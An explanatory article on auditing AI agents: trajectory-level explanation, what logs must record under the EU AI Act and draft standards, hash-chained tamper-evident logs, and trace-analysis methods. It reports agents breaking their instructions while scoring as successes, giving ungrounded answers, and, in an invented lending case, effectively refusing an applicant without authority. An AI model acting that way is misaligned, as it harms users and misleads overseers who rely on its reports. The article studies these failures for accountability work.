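# Auditing AI agents: explaining whole sequences of decisions for compliance, safety and accountability

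## Why auditing an agent means explaining a sequence of decisions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, each of which can depend on what came before. Examples include a language model that changes flight bookings through an airline's reservation system, the software that drives an automated vehicle, and a program that carries out a large share order as a series of small trades. In an audit, someone who neither built nor runs the agent examines whether it meets stated criteria.

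What the auditor has to judge is usually a whole run. The full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run is a trajectory, which Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write as

τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, …, sT)

Here s0 is the agent's internal state at the start, a0 is the action it takes from that state (such as sending a message or calling a tool), and o0 is what it observes in return. That observation feeds into the next state, s1, and so on until the run ends in sT. A step is one action and the observation that follows it. Chaduvula and colleagues define success and failure for the whole trajectory, because a failure may not come from any single wrong decision.

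An auditor seldom has the trajectory itself and works instead from the execution trace, the stored record of the run, which may be incomplete or altered. Papers use these terms differently. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) calls the execution histories "agentic traces", while *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses "trajectory" for the log and "procedure" for everything the agent did, saw and told people. This distinction matters in an audit because a log can list every tool call in the right order without showing whether the agent told the customer the truth.

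An explanation tells someone who has to judge a trajectory why it went as it did. It is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the behaviour. A persuasive explanation can be unfaithful, and people give such explanations too. Baier, Keane and colleagues warn that someone who has to justify a choice may give a good justification that does not match the choice (*Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a September 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science).

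### An invented case: the application that lapsed

Suppose a lender uses an agent to prepare loan applications. The agent is allowed to ask an applicant for any document on an approved list. Only a loan officer may refuse an application, and must give reasons. An application lapses if a document is still outstanding on day 60. The lender's assessment form requires recent bank statements, tax returns and, for the self-employed, a letter from an accountant. A self-employed carpenter applies and encloses his bank statements.

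| Step | Day | What the agent asks for | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0, o0 | 2 | Two years of tax returns | He sends them on day 10 |
| a1, o1 | 17 | A letter from his accountant | He sends it on day 30 |
| a2, o2 | 37 | Contracts with his main clients | He sends them on day 47 |
| a3, o3 | 54 | New bank statements, because those on file are more than 45 days old | No reply by day 60, and the application lapses |

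If the auditor looked only at the last step, she would learn that a request for documents went unanswered and the file closed. She would probably conclude that the applicant had lost interest.

She checks the four requests one at a time against the approved list and finds that the lender permitted all of them. Each request is also reasonable, since a carpenter's income is harder to establish than a salary. She records four passes and no refusal.

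When she reads the whole sequence, she sees that the agent could have sent the file to a loan officer by day 30, when it held everything on the assessment form. Instead, the agent asked for the client contracts. The bank statements were recent when the carpenter applied, but they went out of date while the agent collected other papers one at a time, waiting a week before each new request. The delay from the earlier requests therefore led to the fourth. The carpenter answered three of the four requests and received neither a loan nor reasons. The lender had in effect refused him, but credit law commonly requires reasons when a lender issues a refusal, and nobody had issued one.

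To learn why the agent behaved this way, the auditor would need to compare this sequence with other applicants' trajectories. The agent may ask for one document too many whenever income is irregular, or only with certain kinds of applicant. Cao and colleagues list the second possibility, demanding additional verification from some groups of users, among the risks that outcome measures overlook. The agent's own reason for the last request, that the statements were too old, would not help much, even though it is true. If the agent forwards salaried applicants' files with statements just as old, their age did not cause the request, and the explanation does not faithfully describe the decision.

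Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, give examples from hospital discharge and mobile-network scheduling in which individually permitted actions together break a rule, with no attacker involved. A run can also end acceptably despite breaking rules along the way. In one that Sharma and colleagues analyse, an airline customer with seven reservations suspected double bookings, and the agent found the conflicts and cancelled two reservations. The run received full marks on the benchmark, which compares the final database and the agent's closing message with a reference answer. It scored 85 out of 100 on the researchers' own tool, AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check the run against them. Four times, the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. It had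 also never looked the reservations up again to confirm the cancellations. The missing check matters more in practice, because a tool call can fail silently, but it is weaker evidence of a broken rule, because the requirement came from a plan that AgentPex had predicted for the task.

Cao and colleagues counted such cases by running three models, GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, through simulated retail and airline customer service, four times per task. They credited a run as a success only if the agent had also kept the rules, described them correctly, reported its data and its own actions accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes failed this stricter test, with GPT-5 at the low end. In retail, Mistral's success rate dropped from 68% to 16%, putting it behind Kimi,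 which it had beaten on the ordinary score.

GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, so the reliability of the results depends heavily on the human checks. Human reviewers confirmed 89.3% of 150 randomly drawn verdicts and, depending on the model, 93.8% to 95.2% of the 131 suspect successes in the airline tasks. The test also treats minor and serious violations alike, disqualifying a run for a misstated rule as well as for a forbidden cancellation. The percentages are best taken as evidence that the problem is common on this benchmark with models from 2025. They do not measure how much harm such runs would do to real customers.

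### Was the rule kept, will the system be safe, who answers for the harm

Audits for compliance, safety and accountability each need a different kind of explanation. To decide whether the agent followed a rule, the auditor needs an account of what happened in the run under review, described in the rule's terms. To judge whether the system will be safe, she needs an account of how the agent chooses its actions in general, because her judgment concerns future runs. To decide who is accountable for a harm, she needs a causal account that identifies where a different action would have prevented it and which party controlled that step.

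*Proof of Execution* (2026) divides compliance into several questions: whether each step was authorised, whether the system stayed within the rules in force, whether its lasting changes correspond to permitted actions, and whether anyone can reconstruct the trajectory. An auditor could check the carpenter's application against that list and find nothing wrong. The lender had no rule against a series of permitted requests, but it did have a rule that only a loan officer may refuse an application. Whether the agent broke that rule depends on whether letting an application run out counts as refusing it. Even a detailed record of the run can't settle that question, but the auditor would need to see the whole run to notice it.

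For safety, the carpenter's own case matters less than whether the agent keeps asking for documents whenever income is irregular, since it would then do the same to later applicants. To assign responsibility, the auditor has to separate what each party contributed. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Here the lender is the deployer, and it set the 60-day limit. The practice of asking for one document at a time might come from the provider's model or from the lender's instructions.

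The Dagstuhl participants drew a related distinction between looking backward, at the states and transitions that led to the present, and looking forward, at those the agent anticipates. They broadly agreed that no one explanation suits every purpose. Baier and colleagues also report a practical difficulty that applies directly to audits. A question such as "Why did you open the door?" leaves out the alternative the questioner has in mind, and the answer depends on it. For example, the agent's third and fourth requests explain why the carpenter's application lapsed rather than reaching a loan officer, while the lender's time limit explains why it lapsed rather than staying open.

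### The decision sequence, the algorithm and the environment

Baier, Keane and colleagues followed up the seminar with *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They describe sequential decision-making as an agent making a series of related decisions over time in pursuit of a goal, where earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states may all influence each decision. They name three things to explain.

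The decision sequence covers the agent's actions, the states it passed through, its goals and choices, and whatever influenced them, such as human instructions or its own history. For the carpenter, this is the table above with the reasons filled in. The decision algorithm turns a situation into the next action. In the lending agent, it would include the language model and perhaps an instruction to complete every file before passing it on. That instruction could explain all four requests. The environment includes the setting the agent acts in, the agent's picture of that setting, and any mismatch between the two.

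In this case, the audit needs to cover the environment as well as the agent's choices. Without the 60-day limit, the same four requests would only have caused a delay. If nobody had told the agent about the limit, it had no way of knowing that another request would lead to a refusal. An auditor who looked only at the agent's choices would then blame the agent for the refusal, and the lender might retrain or replace it while the limit stayed in place.

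### Why methods for single predictions do not carry over

Most techniques for explaining AI systems take a model that maps an input x to an output y, written y = f(x), and try to identify what in x produced y. Feature attribution, the best-known family, scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. For the lending agent's fourth request, it might well give the date on the bank statements a high score. That could correctly explain the request, but it would not help the auditor understand why the applicant never got a decision.

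Part of the difficulty is that an agent produces some of its own input over a trajectory. The statements were old because of what the agent had done since day 2, and a method that takes the input as given cannot trace their age back to those actions. The input also comes from several sources. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) lists user messages, the agent's responses, tool interactions, retrieved observations, memory and system instructions among the components that may have contributed to a behaviour.

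Explaining a single action also tends to leave out its purpose. Researchers have applied feature attribution to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward). Such an agent learns a policy, a function that maps its situation to its next action, and attribution can show which features of the situation favoured an action. Baier and colleagues point out that this does not explain how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent expects to handle the consequences. Chaduvula and colleagues criticise attribution on similar grounds for language-model agents, where people want to know why the agent chose a tool, abandoned a strategy or failed to recover from an error. In their experiments, attribution could rank the kinds of fault associated with failure across many runs, but could not reliably find the fault in a particular run.

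An auditor can explain each decision in a trajectory separately and read the explanations together, which helps if something connects them. Research on automated planning has long used causal links for this, justifying each action by what it contributes to the plan's success. But a plan can have hundreds or thousands of steps, which makes it hard even to communicate. According to the Dagstuhl report, existing work either explains isolated actions, which misses the sequence, or summarizes an agent's whole learned policy, which is often too general to help.

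The field's focus on single outputs is fairly recent. Developers of expert systems, earlier programs built on encoded specialist knowledge, long believed that a system had to be able to justify its decisions before it could be deployed. According to Baier and colleagues, modern explainable AI took much of its identity from a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website of an explainable-AI toolkit. Many of the early advances concerned classifiers, which assign inputs to categories, and research often overlooked sequences of decisions.

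DARPA's explainable AI programme was meant to cover sequences of decisions from the start, however. The agency's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists two problem areas: classifying events in multimedia data and constructing decision policies for an autonomous system. Slides by DARPA's David Gunning likewise pair a classification task with a reinforcement-learning task, but their example explanation comes from an image classifier, which identifies a cat by its fur, whiskers and claws.

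Work on explaining sequences has continued on a smaller scale. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists thirteen works in a separate category for sequence-level methods. Six compare what the agent did with an alternative sequence, four identify the elements of a sequence that most affected the agent's objective, and three make the formal model of the task readable to people. Such methods mostly assume a task with defined states and rewards, which an agent that corresponds with loan applicants usually does not have.

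## What the record of an agent's run must contain

The auditor of the carpenter's loan application could see that four permitted requests together amounted to a refusal because she had a record of all four, in order and with dates. Agents' logs often contain less, since engineers mostly keep them to find faults. A log that helps an engineer find a crashed program may omit the instruction the agent was following or the document it had just read.

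An auditor who wants to reconstruct a run needs a record that establishes what happened at each step. If she wants to replay the run by running the agent again from the record, the record must also contain everything that could make the second run differ from the first. For this, *Proof of Execution* lists the versions of the planning component and the model, snapshots of the rules in force and of the agent's memory, the definitions of its tools, the random seeds, and every external input as the agent received it.

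### What each field lets an auditor establish

The record should name the exact model and the version of its standing instructions (the system prompt) at every step, because both can change during a long run. The carpenter's application stayed open for 60 days. If the provider replaced the model on day 35, one system made the first two requests and another made the last two. An auditor without version numbers would look for one cause of all four requests and would not know which system to test.

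She also needs the instruction the agent received for this run. Suppose a loan officer had typed "don't send me this one until it's complete". Without that message, she cannot tell whether the agent misread its instruction or followed a bad one.

The list of tools available at each step shows what else the agent could have done. The agent could have sent the carpenter's file to a loan officer by day 30 only if it had a tool for doing so. If the lender had switched that tool off and the record didn't show this, the auditor could blame the agent for failing to do something it couldn't do.

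For each tool call, the record needs the arguments the agent supplied and the result it got back. For example, the carpenter never answered the request from day 54. If the entry reads only "request sent", an auditor can't tell whether he ignored the message or never received it. The address and the mail server's reply would probably show which happened.

An agent that works over weeks usually saves notes to memory and reads them back later. On day 37 it may have read a note that the bank statements were on file, with no mention of their date. If the record omits what the agent saved and retrieved, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent overlooked the age of the statements or had lost that information. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), lists memory among the things an agent should expose, along with its goals, beliefs, plans, tool inputs and outputs,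 rules and outcomes. *AGENTSAFE*, a governance framework by three IBM employees, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), would also log the agent's confidence and its intention in making each call. The agent reports both of these itself, so they are weaker evidence than the record of the call.

The record should include the permissions in force at the time of each action. With only today's list of approved documents, the auditor could not tell whether the lender already permitted the request for client contracts on day 37 or added it to the list later.

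If a person approved an action, the record needs to show who approved it, when, and what information they had. The word "approved" alone doesn't distinguish a loan officer who read the file from one who clicked through forty prompts in a minute. In the design by Khan and colleagues, the operator sees the proposed action, the reasons for it and its projected effects, and the system logs whether the operator approved, changed or refused it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough where people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

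When several agents take part, the record has to link their logs. For example, the lender might use a second agent to close files on day 60. The logs would show a routine wait for documents by the first agent and a routine closure by the second. Unless an identifier connects the two logs, the auditor cannot establish that the first agent's delay caused the second to close the file.

Finally, the machines need synchronised clocks. If the mail server's clock runs ten minutes ahead, a reply that arrived five minutes before the deadline will appear late. *Proof of Execution* treats each machine's clock as advisory and relies on a time and a sequence number assigned by a single recorder.

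### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act requires far less detail than this. Its logging duties cover high-risk systems, which include many used for credit, recruitment and public benefits. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the Act does not mention agents by name, and that a system may not count as high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions. The lender might argue that its agent only collects papers for a loan officer, but the carpenter could reply that the application never reached one, which would be good evidence against that claim.

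The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in operation. Article 12 prescribes specific fields for only one use, the remote identification of people by their biometric data. For that use, the log must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Those fields suit a system that does one search at a time, but an auditor could learn very little from them about a run in which each action depends on earlier ones.

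Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. In the European Commission's *Article 26* text, the period must also suit the system's intended purpose, and other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change it. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. A deployer has to keep only the logs under its control. If an agent uses an outside booking service or another company's agent, a firm that is neither provider nor deployer may hold part of the execution trace.

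The article does not say when the six months begin, which matters for long runs. Suppose the lender deletes each entry when it turns six months old, and the auditor arrives on day 210. The first two requests have already been deleted. She sees an accountant's letter arrive on day 30, then a request for contracts and another for fresh bank statements, but she can't tell that the carpenter had sent recent statements at the start. Starting the retention period when the whole run ends would prevent this, and the phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably requires it.

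These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that this law took effect on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety law.

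### The draft standards

Two draft standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, could supply the detail that the Act omits. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has circulated the European draft for comment as its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard provides the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

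Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was still at the enquiry stage. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave providers about six months before the first duties apply. A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, set 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comment on that draft (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

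The European draft handles sequences better than the Act does. Under the draft, events can form a sequence or causal chain, and an expected change that fails to occur counts as an event. A provider could therefore log that a complete application had not reached a loan officer, although someone would first have to decide that complete applications should. The draft also requires the provider to keep logs, if a harm would be irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

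Its test of traceability is narrower, and the carpenter's run would probably pass it. An authority or the provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

The November 2025 text of the international draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires logs to connect events only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. It only recommends keeping entries in the order of the events, again where feasible. These qualifications may do little harm for a classifier, but an agent's log without links or order is just a list of actions. The draft also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a reason to record broadly at first and cut back later.

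In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Earlier that month, its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on how organisations should identify and authorise agents and trace actions back to them. Both were starting points for standards, and neither contained a finished list of log fields.

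### How hash-chained and signed logs work

Even a record with every field is of little use if someone can change it without being detected. Article 12 does not require protection against tampering, and Khan and colleagues list the lack of signed action logs as a gap in current governance. The usual remedy relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint.

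In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. With H for the hash function and e1, e2 and e3 for the contents of three entries:

h1 = H(e1), h2 = H(h1, e2), h3 = H(h2, e3)

Here is the end of the carpenter's run, with invented four-character fingerprints in place of the real ones, which are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
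| 1 | Day 37: agent requests client contracts | none | 4f9a |
| 2 | Day 47: contracts arrive | 4f9a | c27b |
| 3 | Day 54: agent requests new bank statements | c27b | 81de |

If an employee changes "Day 47" to "Day 53" in entry 2 to make the carpenter look slow, the entry's fingerprint changes from c27b to, say, 0b66. Entry 3 still contains c27b, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds the mismatch.

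The employee could get round this by recalculating entry 3 as well, which a computer can do almost instantly. To prevent this, a separate service signs each fingerprint with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee who lacks the private key can rewrite the entries but cannot sign the new versions. For the same reason, neither the agent nor the people under audit should hold the key.

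Deleting the end of the log is easier. If the employee removes entry 3, the two remaining entries still form a valid signed chain. To notice the loss, the auditor needs another source for the chain's original length. The operator can send her the latest fingerprint and the number of entries every hour, or the recorder can write a signed closing entry at the end of each run.

A valid chain also does not prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the agent logged a request as successful when the mail server had rejected it, the chain preserves the false entry as securely as a true one. The chain does not prove that the log is complete either, because an action that the agent took through an unlogged route leaves no gap in the numbering. Even a log of three trivial fields could have an external key, a receipt for every action and a verifiable chain, yet be useless for identifying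 risks. Help Net Security's contributor, who is building a signing product, therefore overstates the case in claiming that any implementation with those features will satisfy the purpose of Article 12.

### Recording the authorisation as well

*Proof of Execution*, by two employees of AlphaBitCore, tries to prevent missing entries by controlling how the agent acts. Each run starts from a contract that records whom the agent acts for, what it may do, which rules apply and for how long. When the agent proposes an action, a gateway checks it against the contract and signs a decision to allow or deny it. Only one component, the effector, holds the credentials to change anything. Before making a change, it must send an entry to the recorder and wait for a sealed acknowledgement. If only the effector really has those credentials, every change within the system's boundary is recorded before it happens.

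A validator then checks the contract C, the trace T and the replay information R:

PoE(C, T, R) = 1 ⟺ WF ∧ I1 ∧ I2 ∧ I3 ∧ I4 ∧ I5a

WF requires the record to be well formed. I1 requires a valid contract and an initial permission. I2 requires each action with an effect to point to a gateway decision that allowed it. I3 forbids any effect after a denial. I4 covers the hash chain and signatures, and I5a checks that the stated replay information matches its fingerprint. The system issues a certificate only if all of these conditions hold.

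The paper also sets an upper limit on an attacker's chance of getting a false record past the validator. The limit is the chance of breaking the cryptography plus three terms for ordinary failures: a change that never entered the trace, an input that nobody declared, and a faulty clock. Because the first is tiny, the remaining risk comes mostly from how an organisation manages its credentials and equipment. The paper gives no values for the three failure terms.

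In tests on a single machine, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which lengthened a minimal task by 65.9% and a batch of fifty parallel tasks by 4.4%. The researchers also ran 10,000 trials of each of two classes of attack. One class made writes that bypassed the gateway, and the other replaced, reordered or deleted entries. The validator rejected every altered trace and no unaltered one. The paper acknowledges that this was bound to happen, since the attacks broke exactly the conditions that the validator checks. The tests did not cover stolen credentials, and the validator cannot reject a change that leaves no entry.

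A certificate shows only that the agent stayed within its contract, so the carpenter's run would have qualified for one. The record also includes the authorisation for each request, which would help the auditor find out who decided that the agent could keep making requests.

### Flight recorders, vehicle recorders and the Cruise crash

Aviation recorders capture data whether or not anyone thinks it is relevant. US rules list 88 parameters for newer airliners, and the flight data recorder samples them continuously and keeps the last 25 hours. An investigator can therefore examine a control movement that looked unimportant at the time. Evidence can still be lost, however, because recorders overwrite old data. After a door plug blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 in January 2024, nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder in time. It kept only two hours of sound, and the US National Transportation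 Safety Board found that it had overwritten the whole event.

UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to carry a recorder. It stores each activation and deactivation of the system, each demand that the driver take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and severe failures, with the date, the time to the second and the software version. If two events share a timestamp, the data must still show which came first, a firmer rule than the recommendation in the ISO draft. An investigator can tell from the recorder whether the driver or the system was in control. The recorder was not designed to show what the system perceived or why it acted, so the investigator needs the manufacturer's own data for that.

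Access to that data became the central issue after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless vehicle owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise vehicle braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

When the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, it said Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the first stop, and that it had learned of the later movement from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm Cruise hired to review the matter found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, probably with connection problems, and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The written reports are clearer evidence, because Cruise's early crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration,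 the federal regulator, left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order in September 2024, and in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

Without the missing seconds, the sequence shows another driver causing the collision and the automated vehicle braking for a person it could hardly have avoided. In the full sequence, the vehicle also makes a harmful decision to pull over. According to Cruise's recall notice, it should have stayed put, but its software had misclassified the impact as a collision from the side. An engineer who saw only the shorter sequence would have had no reason to look for that fault, which affected 950 vehicles.

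The regulators needed direct access to Cruise's data, or at least an independent way to tell where the recording ended. A hash chain inside the company would not have helped them, because Cruise had the complete record throughout.

### Long retention, privacy and trade secrets

A complete execution trace contains much that people have reasons to keep private. The carpenter's would include his tax returns and his clients' names. Storage costs are a smaller obstacle. In the *Proof of Execution* prototype, a standard eight-event run compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes, so six months of records at 10,000 runs a day would take up about 2 gigabytes. Adding the documents and tool responses needed for replay could multiply that by ten to a hundred, which most lenders could still afford.

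The legal difficulty is greater. EU data protection law lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, while an auditor may need the data long after the loan application has closed. Removing names only partly solves the problem, because the auditor needs to know which group each applicant belonged to in order to check whether the agent treats some groups worse than others.

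Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so engineers can keep sensitive documents in a separate store that allows deletion and put only their fingerprints in the chain. If the lender later deletes the accountant's letter, the chain still shows that a letter arrived on day 30, but the auditor can no longer read it or replay the steps that used it. If the deleted data was short and predictable, such as a date of birth, someone could recover it by hashing every possible date until a fingerprint matched. Engineers can prevent this by adding a random value before hashing and deleting it along with the data.

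Trade secrets raise a similar problem for system prompts and model details, which a provider may not want to show even to the deployer. *Proof of Execution* mentions certificates that would prove a run had passed the checks without revealing the trace, but leaves them to future work. Raza and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for auditors, containing a summary of the agent's plan, traces of its tool use, fingerprints of the evidence and measures of fairness. They have not tested it on a deployed system. The packet would be easier to share than a full trace, but the company under audit would choose what went into it, much as Cruise chose what to put in its crash reports. If the auditor had a right to obtain a document later, the fingerprints would let her confirm that it was the original.

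Aviation deals with the same conflict by recording fully and restricting access. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing cockpit voice recordings to the public, although its investigators can listen to all of them. For agents, this seems better than logging less, because a regulator who can restrict access later still has no way to recover a step that nobody recorded.

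## Methods for explaining a whole trajectory

With a complete record of the carpenter's application, the auditor still has to work out why the file lapsed. She could compare the agent's run on his application with many other runs, or change one step and run the agent again. She would learn different things from each, and the second would need much more help from the lender.

### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

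Chaduvula and colleagues tested whether feature attribution, which suits single predictions, also helps to diagnose an agent's failures. They began with a single-prediction task, sorting online job advertisements into IT and non-IT posts. They trained two classifiers and scored the influence of individual words with two common attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. They then altered the inputs slightly and checked whether the words kept their ranking. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. The higher figure means that the logistic regression's explanations were stable, though stable explanations can still be wrong.

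For agents, they used two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer-service tasks, in which OpenAI's o4-mini used tools to search, rebook and cancel flights. AssistantBench tasks require finding information across several websites, and an agent running GPT-4.1 attempted 33 of them. GPT-5 then read each execution trace and marked whether it contained any of six kinds of fault, such as calling a tool wrongly, choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the state of the task (for example, cancelling a flight and later treating it as still booked). GPT-5 was not told whether the benchmark had scored the run as a success.

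In the airline tasks, GPT-5 found state-tracking errors in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one.

These figures rest on few runs. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide in about 3% of samples of this size (Fisher's exact test), and the researchers looked at six kinds of fault on each benchmark, which makes a chance finding more likely. On AssistantBench, state-tracking errors did not predict failure at all, but only two runs succeeded there, so that result provides little evidence either way.

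State-tracking errors and failure go together in the data, but this does not establish that the errors reduce the chance of success, as the paper's abstract says. A customer who wants to change three bookings gives the agent more to keep track of and more ways to fail, so errors and failures would rise together even if neither caused the other. The judge could also read the whole conversation, so it may have been more likely to flag mistakes in a run that visibly ended badly. In the same data, GPT-5 flagged faulty tool calls in 45% of successful runs and only 32% of failed ones. Read causally, those figures would imply that faulty calls help, which is implausible. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that agents with this flag may have been attempting more complex tool use, and they acknowledge that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation.

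They also distinguish between slow and fast failures. In the airline tasks, small inconsistencies built up until the agent could no longer recover. On AssistantBench, a single wrong choice of tool was often enough to end the run. The carpenter's application was a slow failure, which makes it harder to explain by pointing to one step.

The paper proposes presenting such findings in a Minimal Explanation Packet. Raza and colleagues, some of whom also wrote this paper, recommend the packet as a record for auditors. This paper's version contains the explanation, the evidence for it, and the results of checks on its reliability. For the carpenter, the explanation might be that the agent kept requesting documents after the file was complete. The evidence would include the four requests, the assessment form and the agent's instructions. The checks might include the judge's fault labels and a test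 of whether the agent does the same thing when run again.

The auditor could then reject the explanation and still use the evidence, which is an improvement on a fluent summary without evidence. However, the paper uses the packet's parts to organise its own analysis and does not test whether a packet helps people judge runs more accurately. It also leaves tests that change a step and observe the result to future work.

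### Comparing what the agent did with what it had found out

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditors who have only a single run and so cannot compare failures with successes. The method checks what the agent treated as settled against the evidence in the trace.

The software first converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps, separating what the agent sent to its tools from what the tools returned. A language model then splits the user's goal into requirements small enough to check one at a time. At every step t, it proposes three values for each requirement r, each of them 1 or 0:

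- βₜ(r), the behavioural commitment, is 1 if the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled.
- εₜ,int(r), the internal evidence, is 1 if something the agent itself produced, such as a note or a tool input, supports it.
- εₜ,ext(r), the external evidence, is 1 if something the environment returned supports it.

The language model must cite the place in the trace that supports each 1. Ordinary code then discards any citation that points to nothing or to the wrong kind of entry. It looks up the resulting combination in a fixed table.

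| β | ε int | ε ext | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully grounded |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self grounded |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine gap |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed internal evidence |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed external evidence |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed recognition |

The agent's behaviour matches its evidence in the upper four rows but not in the lower four. The software collects each step's actions, observations, values and mismatches in a structured report. A language model turns the report into a short narrative, under instructions to mention only what it contains.

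Suppose a loan officer asks the lending agent what the carpenter earned in each of the last two tax years, and whether his bank statements are less than 45 days old. The agent opens the earlier tax return and reads an income of 34,000. It tries to open the later return and gets an error. It then opens the bank statements, which are 20 days old. Finally, it replies that he earned 34,000 in both years and that it could not establish how old the statements were. At that point the three requirements look like this:

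| Requirement | Agent's reply | β | ε int | ε ext | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, earlier year | 34,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded |
| Income, later year | 34,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded |
| Age of bank statements | Not established | 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed external evidence |

The loan officer would learn from the narrative that the agent never managed to read the later return, and that it had found the date of the statements but not used it. If the carpenter earned 34,000 in both years, checking the answer against the facts would not have exposed the guess.

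The weakest part of the scheme is the behavioural commitment, because a language model has to infer it from the next action. When the agent moved on from the unreadable return to the bank statements, it may have considered the later income settled or meant to come back to it. The final reply resolves this ambiguity in the example, but it may not resolve every such ambiguity in a long run.

If the agent had written "later year: same" in its notes before replying, this internal evidence would have changed the label from "ungrounded" to "self grounded", and the mismatch would have disappeared. An auditor should therefore check the self-grounded entries too, because the label doesn't show how far an agent's stated reasoning counts as evidence.

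The report's findings also depend on the list of requirements, which comes from the user's goal. In the carpenter's full run, the list might require the file to hold everything on the assessment form. The request for client contracts on day 37 would then count as missed external evidence, because the last necessary document had arrived a week earlier. If the goal was only to collect documents, the report might contain no mismatch.

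Vineis and colleagues tried the method on 548 traces from agents of three designs that answered research questions. A human annotator wrote reference reports for 32 of the traces. The score was the share of reference entries that the software reproduced without error, so an entry with a single wrong citation did not count. Their method scored 0.82 on average, while the same language model scored 0.06 when asked to fill in the entire report at once.

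Their score fell to 0.64 on other researchers' published traces, which contained mostly the agent's reasoning and no explicit tool calls. Auditors should probably expect a score closer to this, since they usually work from logs that someone else designed.

Human reviewers gave overall approval to 97% of the narratives, compared with 31% of those that the language model wrote directly from the trace. They rejected 46% of the direct narratives as unfaithful, and none of the others. The reviewers judged only whether a narrative matched the trace, so "faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the field. A narrative that matches the trace exactly can still be wrong about what produced the behaviour.

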